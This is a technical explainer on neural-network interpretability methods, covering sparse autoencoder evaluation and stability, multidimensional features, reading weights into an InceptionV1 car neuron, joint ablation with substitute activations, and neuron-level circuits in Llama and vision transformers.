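Bigger dictionaries often did worse on this test. With TopK SAEs trained on the bird images, matches with the labels improved up to 2,048 elements, but responses to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE types responded less well to edits at the largest sizes. A larger dictionary has more elements, so some will match a label by luck. Klotz and colleagues recommended moderate sizes, but the best size varied with the SAE type and the images.

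They also ran their measures on an SAE with random, untrained weights. Its response to edits was close to zero, and it matched labels much worse than trained SAEs did. But a popular coherence score barely changed. That score uses another network to measure how similar the images that strongly activate an element are.

The choice of the other network matters too. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that the average similarity between any two images was 0.52 when measured with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3. Even an arbitrary set of images therefore scores as fairly coherent when measured with CLIP.

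They proposed scoring an element by comparing which other elements are active on the images that activate it. If one image activates elements 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2 and 5, the images share two of five elements, so the pair scores 0.4. An element's score is the average over all pairs of images that activate it. An element for bird wings would score well, because elements for beaks and feathers are usually active with it. An element for the colour red might score badly even if it responded to nothing else, because red appears on things as different as strawberries and fire engines. The score measures how consistently an element is active with the same other elements, which depends only partly on whether it has a single meaning.

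### Whether a second run finds the same elements

A trained network's neurons are fixed, but the elements of a dictionary depend on how it is trained. If training the dictionary again gives different elements, it's hard to claim that either set shows how the layer's activity really divides up.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* trained a second SAE, from a different random start, for each of its six vision transformers. It counted an element as stable if the second dictionary contained an element whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.5. This threshold is lenient, since two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart. The share of stable elements ranged from 50.1 per cent for CLIP to 83.7 per cent for DINOv2. Leaving out the unstable elements changed the clicking scores by at most 3.3 points, so people could locate unstable elements about as easily as stable ones.

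Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to language models in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They counted an element as shared only if it had a one-to-one partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of shared elements rose from 2.2 per cent with 5 million vectors to 28.9 per cent with 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million vectors. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right elements, at least in language models.

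Two dictionaries can have different elements and still cover the same part of activation space. Suppose a layer uses a plane in that space, and an SAE covers it with three elements 120 degrees apart. Non-negative combinations of these elements can reach every point in the plane. A second run might place its three elements halfway between the first three. Each would then be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, with a cosine of 0.5, and none would count as a match, although both dictionaries cover the plane equally well.

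Something like this seems to happen in language models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the elements that differed between runs tended to lie in small groups of dimensions that recurred across runs. These elements also contributed little to reconstruction. This supports the idea that SAEs find something real about a layer, but it weakens claims about any particular element. Anyone making a claim about element 2,782, for example, needs to check that an equivalent element appears in another run.

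### Features that need several dimensions

A single direction suits a property that varies only in how strongly it is present. But a curve's orientation repeats every 360 degrees, so the natural way to represent its angle θ is as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), which takes two dimensions. A dictionary can approximate the circle with, for example, eight elements at 45-degree intervals, much as the ten curve neurons in InceptionV1 divide up the orientations. However, a list of those eight elements doesn't show that they are neighbours on a circle.

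Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, proposed a different kind of description and tested it on the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their method divides activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and describes each vector by its region and its position within it:

h = μᵣ + Wᵣz + noise

Here μᵣ is the centre of region *r*, and the columns of *Wᵣ* are ten directions along which activations in that region vary. In Llama, one region covered films, and its directions separated the genres. Another centred on the word "National", and activations in it varied with how a text used the word.

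This method keeps some of the variation that an activation atlas averages away. In the earlier example, where half the vectors are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), it captures the direction along which they differ from their average, (0.71, −0.71). It still wouldn't show that no vectors lie in the middle, because it assumes a bell-shaped spread around the centre, which makes the middle the most likely place to find one.

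The regions usually worked better than SAE elements for steering the models' output towards a chosen concept. Shafran and colleagues also report that, on average, 75 per cent of the SAE elements active on a text had no clear connection with it. Both results come from language models, and vision networks may differ. The ten directions inside a region aren't individually meaningful, because rotating them together gives an equally good description. A researcher therefore has to study the whole ten-dimensional slice, which is harder to picture than a single direction.

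SAEs can capture features with several dimensions. A researcher can look for elements that point in similar directions or are often active together, then study them as a group. For the curve elements, this should reveal the circle. But the SAE doesn't group the elements itself, and reading them one at a time repeats the mistake of reading the curve neurons one at a time.

### Interactions between elements

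A good dictionary recovers some of what pictures of neurons leave out, because it turns some interactions between neurons into single elements. In the example with fur, wheels and water, nobody could identify water from either neuron alone, but the SAE has an element for it.

Each element is still one direction, though, and like a picture of what activates a neuron most, a picture of what activates an element most doesn't show how it interacts with others. There are also many more elements than neurons. The SAEs for the larger transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* have 7,680 elements each, or 29,487,360 pairs, compared with 130,816 pairs of neurons in layer 4c.

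Those SAEs are sparse, allowing only 38 active elements per image patch, so at most 703 pairs are active at any one position. Someone explaining a particular classification can start with those pairs and ignore the other 29 million.

Elements can also overlap, unlike neuron axes. In the example, water overlaps with both fur and wheels, so subtracting water from an activation vector also removes some of the signal for the other two. An experimenter who removes two elements and finds an unexpected joint effect should check how much of that effect comes from the overlap between the elements.

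### Choosing a method and recognising a bad dictionary

ICA is a sensible choice for finding properties that vary continuously, such as spacing or colour contrast, in a small family of neurons or an early layer. NMF suits a quick summary of one photograph or a few hundred related ones. It needs activations that are never negative, so it works after rectification but not directly on a transformer's residual stream. An SAE can handle both and can list far more features than there are neurons, but it takes much more data and more checking. The SAEs for the six transformers used every patch of about 1.28 million images.

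Someone who has labelled images of a concept may not need any of these methods, because a simple classifier trained on the activation vectors gives a direction for that concept. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, such classifiers matched the labels far better than SAE elements did. But this approach finds only concepts that someone has already labelled.

A dictionary that reconstructs the activations poorly can miss part of what the network does. The SAEs for the six transformers left between 10 and 29 per cent of the variance unexplained, and inspecting only the dictionary's elements can't show how the network uses that remainder. Elements that are never active waste space, and those active on almost every patch are unlikely to mark anything specific. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* excluded any that were active on more than a tenth of patches.

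Other faults are harder to see because the pictures look fine. An untrained SAE may score as well as the trained one on the measure of interpretability, which makes that measure useless for judging the trained one. A "spotted breast" element may have top images full of spotted birds but fail to respond when spots are added to a plain bird. A "dog" element may fail to respond to some dogs because more specific elements respond instead, which only photographs of many breeds would reveal. In a rectified layer, an element with large negative weights points partly outside the region that activations can reach, so a picture of that element alone may show something the layer never represents.

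If most elements have axis-alignment scores very close to 1, the dictionary is probably just repeating the neurons. It may still describe the layer accurately, but pictures of the individual neurons would have been just as useful.

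## Testing how neurons combine in the next layer

An atlas or a dictionary can show that a layer represents wheels and windows together, but not how the network uses the combination, which depends on the weights into the next layer.

A later neuron computes the same kind of weighted sum and rectification as the filters described in the first section. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) gives a general formula, which with rectification becomes

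h′ = ReLU(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations of the earlier neurons, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and *b* is a constant that sets the threshold. An earlier neuron excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative.

Suppose a later neuron has a weight of 1 from a wheel neuron, a weight of −1 from a fur neuron and a constant of −0.5 (all invented numbers). If the wheel neuron has the value 2 and the fur neuron 0, the output is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the fur neuron's value rises to 2 while the wheel neuron's stays the same, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. If the wheel neuron has the value 0, the output is 0 whether or not the fur neuron is active. The fur neuron therefore lowers the output by 1.5 in one case and has no effect in the other, and pictures of the two neurons can't show this difference.

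### The weights into a car detector

As an example of a claim researchers might want to check, OpenAI suggested that neuron 447 in layer 4c detects cars by combining wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues checked this by reading the weights from layer 4b into the neuron.

Judging by its number, neuron 447 belongs to the branch of the layer that uses filters of 5 by 5 positions. Layer 4b has 512 neurons, so 25 × 512 = 12,800 weights connect it to neuron 447. The network doesn't store these weights directly, because the branch first reduces the 512 channels to a much smaller number and then applies the 5 by 5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the two steps together, ignoring the rectification between them.

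The weights from each earlier neuron form a 5 by 5 grid, which shows where in its patch the car neuron responds to that earlier neuron. The car neuron responds to windows at the top and to wheels at the bottom. A third grid connects it to a detector of car bodies.

The arrangement of the parts matters as well as their presence. Consider a simplified version with only two positions and invented weights. A window has a weight of 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, a wheel has a weight of −1 at the top and 1 at the bottom, and the constant is −1. A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which rectification turns into 0. A window at the top without a wheel gives 1 − 1 = 0.

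*Visualizing Weights* (2021), another Distill article, describes a way to look at all 512 earlier neurons at once. At each of the 25 positions, the weights into the car neuron form a direction in layer 4b's activation space, so the feature visualization program can make a picture for that direction. The resulting grid shows windows above wheels. If the neuron responds to several unrelated things at the same position, the method can't separate them.

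The three grids contain 75 of the 12,800 weights, or 0.6 per cent. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects that such an account ignores every other connection without showing how much of the car neuron's response would remain if those connections were removed. *Visualizing Weights* also acknowledges that there is a long tail of small weights and that nobody knows how much they matter. The pruning paper removes connections automatically and measures how well the neuron's behaviour is preserved at each stage. It also extends the circuit back through earlier layers, because explaining a car detector by a wheel detector leaves the wheel detector unexplained.

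Another test is to edit the circuit and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads facing left and right. Over several layers, the two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons then respond to both. Olah (2020) reported in conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. Errors on right-facing animals are a more specific prediction than a general loss of accuracy, and the natural control is to check that the network still recognises animals facing left.

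### Neurons as parts of a computation

A neuron can summarize a photograph poorly and still help explain the network. Rectification acts on each neuron's sum separately, discarding negative results, so anyone following a calculation from layer to layer has to go through the neurons. *Visualizing Weights* considers replacing neurons with a few weighted combinations of them, which are often enough to describe the weights into a whole family of neurons. But rectification acts on individual neurons rather than on these combinations, and each neuron may need a different set.

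Olah compares pictures of neurons to variable names in a computer program. A name helps a programmer follow the code even though it doesn't explain what the program does with the variable. In layer 4d, for example, the car signal spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Following the weights out of neuron 447 reveals this connection, even though the dog neurons' pictures would suggest that they have nothing to do with cars.

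Weights can also show that a network uses a neuron in an unexpected way, even when it is clear what the neuron detects. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) looked at the three neurons with the strongest weights into the "carton" class of a ResNet18. One detected boxes and another detected Chinese text. On a photograph of a carton, the text neuron's contribution came entirely from a watermark. The label "Chinese text" was accurate, but it didn't show that the network treated such text as evidence of cardboard boxes.

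A single weight applies to all of a polysemantic neuron's meanings. Cao and colleagues partly address this by grouping the patches that most excite a target neuron by similar content. They then estimate each earlier neuron's influence on each group separately. If the target responds to both cats and cars, a wheel neuron could have a strong link to the car patches and almost none to the cat patches. The two neurons are still connected by only one set of weights, so editing them to change the response to cars may also change the response to cats.

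### Weights that cancel

Multiplying weights across several layers can hide an effect completely. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of boundary detectors in layer 3b, which respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. They take input from some neurons that respond more to detail on one side and others that respond more to detail on the other.

A small version with invented weights shows what goes wrong. Let *l* and *r* be the amount of fine detail on the left and right. One middle neuron computes ReLU(l − r), another computes ReLU(r − l), and the boundary detector adds them. The detector outputs 1 when one side has a detail level of 1 and the other has none, and 0 when both sides have equal detail. Multiplying the weights along each route from *l* and adding the products gives 1 + (−1) = 0, and the same happens for *r*, which wrongly suggests that detail has no effect on the detector.

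Each input excites the detector in one context and inhibits it in another, so no single number can describe its influence. *Visualizing Weights* suggests measuring the slope on particular images instead, or looking for the largest slope that any image can produce. Researchers can also remove the neurons and run the network without them.

### Removing two neurons together

To test whether neurons A and B interact, an experimenter runs the same photograph through the network four times: with both neurons, without A, without B, and without either. The interaction is the change from removing both neurons minus the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

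The table shows the results for four invented functions when both neurons start at 1 and removal sets them to 0.

| Later response | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(h₁, h₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| \|h₁ − h₂\| | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In the second row, the response equals the larger of the two values. Removing either neuron leaves the other at 1, so the response doesn't change and each neuron looks unimportant when removed separately, as with the redundant pair described earlier. Removing both lowers the response from 1 to 0.

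A network can build this kind of redundancy from ordinary neurons, because for activations that are never negative

max(h₁, h₂) = h₁ + ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

Neuron A contributes to the output directly and also inhibits a route from neuron B. Removing A stops the inhibition, so B's contribution replaces A's. The redundancy also depends on the neurons' values for the photograph. If A is 1 and B is 0.4, removing A lowers the output by 0.6, and the interaction is −0.4 instead of −1.

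For neuron 447, the same procedure could show whether the car detector needs both wheels and windows or adds up the evidence for each. If it needs both, removing either the wheel or the window input should reduce its value to zero on photographs of cars. If it adds them, removing each input should lower its value by roughly the same amount whether or not the other is present, as long as the value stays above zero.

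The experimenter should choose photographs that activate both neurons. If the interaction is −1 when both are active and zero otherwise, and both are active on 1 per cent of photographs, the average over all photographs will be only −0.01. Positive interactions on some photographs can also cancel out negative ones on others in the average. Testing 20 neurons and all their pairs takes 211 runs per photograph, but testing all 512 neurons in layer 4c takes 131,329, so the experimenter usually has to choose a few candidates first.

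Measuring the output as a probability can also make neurons appear to interact when they don't. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the score for one class over another, with no interaction. The probability of that class is 99.8 per cent with both neurons, 95.3 per cent with one and 50 per cent with neither. Removing one neuron lowers the probability by about 4.5 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by almost 50. The pair therefore looks highly redundant, even though their contributions to the score add up. Measuring the score itself, or the next neuron's activation, avoids this problem.

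### What to put in place of a removed value

Setting a neuron to zero can create an activation vector that no image produces. In the earlier example of three on/off neurons, images produced only (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Removing neuron 1 from (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, 0), and removing neuron 2 gives (1, 0, 0), neither of which is in that set. Removing both gives (0, 0, 0), which is. An apparent interaction between the two neurons could therefore arise because the separate removals test the network on impossible vectors and the joint removal doesn't.

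A common alternative is to substitute the neuron's average value over many images. The average is an ordinary value for that neuron, but in the example it would give (0.5, 1, 0), which is also unreachable. Copying the value from a randomly chosen image has the same weakness, because the copied value may not fit the other neurons' unchanged values.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used more closely matched substitute activations in vision transformers. Their dataset paired each photograph with an edited version, in which one program had cut out the main object and another had filled the gap with plausible background. A photograph of a zebra, for example, was paired with the same scene without the zebra. They ran both versions through the network and replaced activations from the original with the corresponding ones from the edited image.

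This keeps the background and removes the object, so the replacement values suit the rest of the scene better than zeros or averages would. If an experimenter removes two neurons this way, both replacement values come from the same image and form a realistic pair. The whole vector can still be unreachable, since it mixes values from two images. In the three-neuron example, any two values determine the third, so changing one neuron alone always makes the vector unreachable. Only replacing the whole vector guarantees a reachable activation, but that no longer isolates the neuron of interest. Repeating an ablation with two or three substitutes makes sense, and an interaction deserves more trust if it appears with all of them.

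Edited photographs also limit what the experiment can detect. A part of the network that responds only to the unchanged background has nearly the same activations for both versions. Swapping those activations therefore changes little, even if the network relies heavily on that part. A study of "fireboat" that removed only the boat could miss the role of the water, which the activation atlas identified as evidence for the class.

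### Structure in the photographs and structure in the network

Joint ablation also bears on a more general argument against studying activations alone. Activations reflect the photographs as well as the network, and someone who looks only at activations can't always tell which of the two they have described. Suppose two neurons' values always fall on a spiral because of some regularity in the world. A map of the activations would show the spiral even if the next layer used the two values separately and would treat a point off the spiral no differently. In that case, the spiral would reflect a pattern in the photographs that the network doesn't use.

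Activations can also fail to show structure that the network uses. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A method that rewards sparsity will produce one element for each combination, even if every later neuron uses colour and shape separately. In another network, later neurons might respond specifically to red squares, and then the combinations would be the better description. The two networks could have identical activations in this layer and differ only in the weights that follow.

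The same problem can arise when several neurons work together on one calculation. For example, ten neurons can approximate x² if the next layer adds their outputs with the right weights. That weighted sum is one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their outputs, and it is the only direction the next layer uses. Principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder would probably find other directions, because nothing in the activations distinguishes this one.

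Researchers who work with activations reply that they can remove or amplify a direction and see whether the output changes as expected. This check should expose a pattern that the network ignores, like the spiral, but a direction that is only close to the one the network uses may also pass. These researchers also point out that a dictionary can be useful without matching the network's own divisions. For example, if it has separate elements for red squares and red circles, someone can add up their effects on a later neuron to find the effect of redness. But that person has to know which elements to add, and the activations alone may not show this.

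Another reply is that weights can't be interpreted without data either. Nobody can tell from a classifier's weights alone whether it separates cats from dogs or healthy tissue from tumours. Even proponents of the original argument accept that it doesn't rule out activation methods. But the argument gives a strong reason to check a proposed direction against what later layers do before claiming that the network uses it.

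*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines the two sources of evidence in language models. It uses transcoders, which are trained like sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. One method describes elements from the learned weights, without a dataset. It matched or beat existing methods for elements whose meaning doesn't depend on context. For elements that depend on interactions with other parts of the network, a second method traces how each activation arises.

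### About a hundred neurons in a language model

Recent work on language models suggests that neurons may be better units for tracing a computation than many researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms.

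They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying the change in its value between paired sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, by the slope of the score difference. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the others to their average values. Two measures show how good the chosen set is:

faithfulness = (score with only the set intact − score with all ablated) / (full score − score with all ablated)

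completeness = (score with only the set ablated − score with all ablated) / (full score − score with all ablated)

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough to produce the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. Completeness is needed to detect redundancy. For max(h₁, h₂) with both neurons at 1, a set containing only neuron 1 has a faithfulness of 1. But if neuron 1 is ablated, neuron 2 still produces the same output, so the set's completeness is also 1, the worst result.

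About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues count each one separately at each word position, so the share is even smaller than 100 or 200 out of 458,752. With their best ranking method, the sets of neurons were about as small as sets of sparse autoencoder elements that did the same job, and about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP layer's output. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference between neurons and output coordinates to the neurons' privileged basis, which the output lacks.

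Arora and colleagues needed far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. A list of 100 neurons therefore narrows the search for interactions but doesn't describe them.

In a harder task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, "state", didn't alter the top answer. The researchers acknowledged that the full circuits still contained too many neurons for a person to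 interpret easily.

These results come from Llama and Gemma language models, so they don't show how many neurons an image classifier needs. Vision transformers also have MLP neurons, which is a reason to expect similar results. But Arora and colleagues suggest that compact circuits may form more easily in the gated MLPs of recent language models, which multiply two signals. Many image classifiers don't have gated MLPs. Choosing between two forms of a verb is also a much narrower task than choosing among 1,000 classes. The closest evidence from vision is Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that removing 10 to 15 neurons from AlexNet's conv5 could destroy its accuracy on a class. That resembles a good completeness score, but it doesn't show that the same neurons would be enough on their own.

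### Circuits in vision models

Researchers generally call such a set of parts and the connections between them a circuit. In the definition from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the parts can be features or larger components of the network, so two studies of "circuits" may work at very different scales. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes research on circuits as more limited in vision than in language, and analyzing weights by hand as impractical for large models.

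Żukowska and colleagues automated the search for important connections in the vision transformers ViT-B and OpenCLIP. They treated each attention head, which moves information between image patches, and each MLP layer as a single part. Each part adds its result to the residual stream, so the program can replace what one part sends to another without changing its other connections. It tests connections one by one and discards those whose replacement barely affects the score for the correct class. Under their rules, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2,041 possible connections.

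The circuits they found preserved the network's behaviour with up to ten times fewer connections than earlier methods needed. They also found circuits behind typographic attacks, in which text written on an image makes OpenCLIP misidentify it. Suppressing the activity associated with those circuits helped correct the errors, which is better evidence that the network uses them than their size alone. But the method treats each MLP layer as a single unit, so it can't show which neurons inside the layer interact. Because it tests connections one at a time, it could also discard one of two redundant connections early on and miss the redundancy.

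*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) works at a finer scale. It notes that polysemantic neurons limited earlier circuit work in InceptionV1's late layers, and uses sparse autoencoder elements instead. To find a connection, it removes one element's direction, looks for the largest change in the next layer's activation vectors, and matches that change to an element there. One circuit found this way ends with an element connecting to three others, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The circuit's main neurons lie in the 5 by 5 branches of successive layers, which suggests that these branches pass related information to one another. Removing one element at a time can still miss redundant pairs, so these circuits would also need joint ablation.
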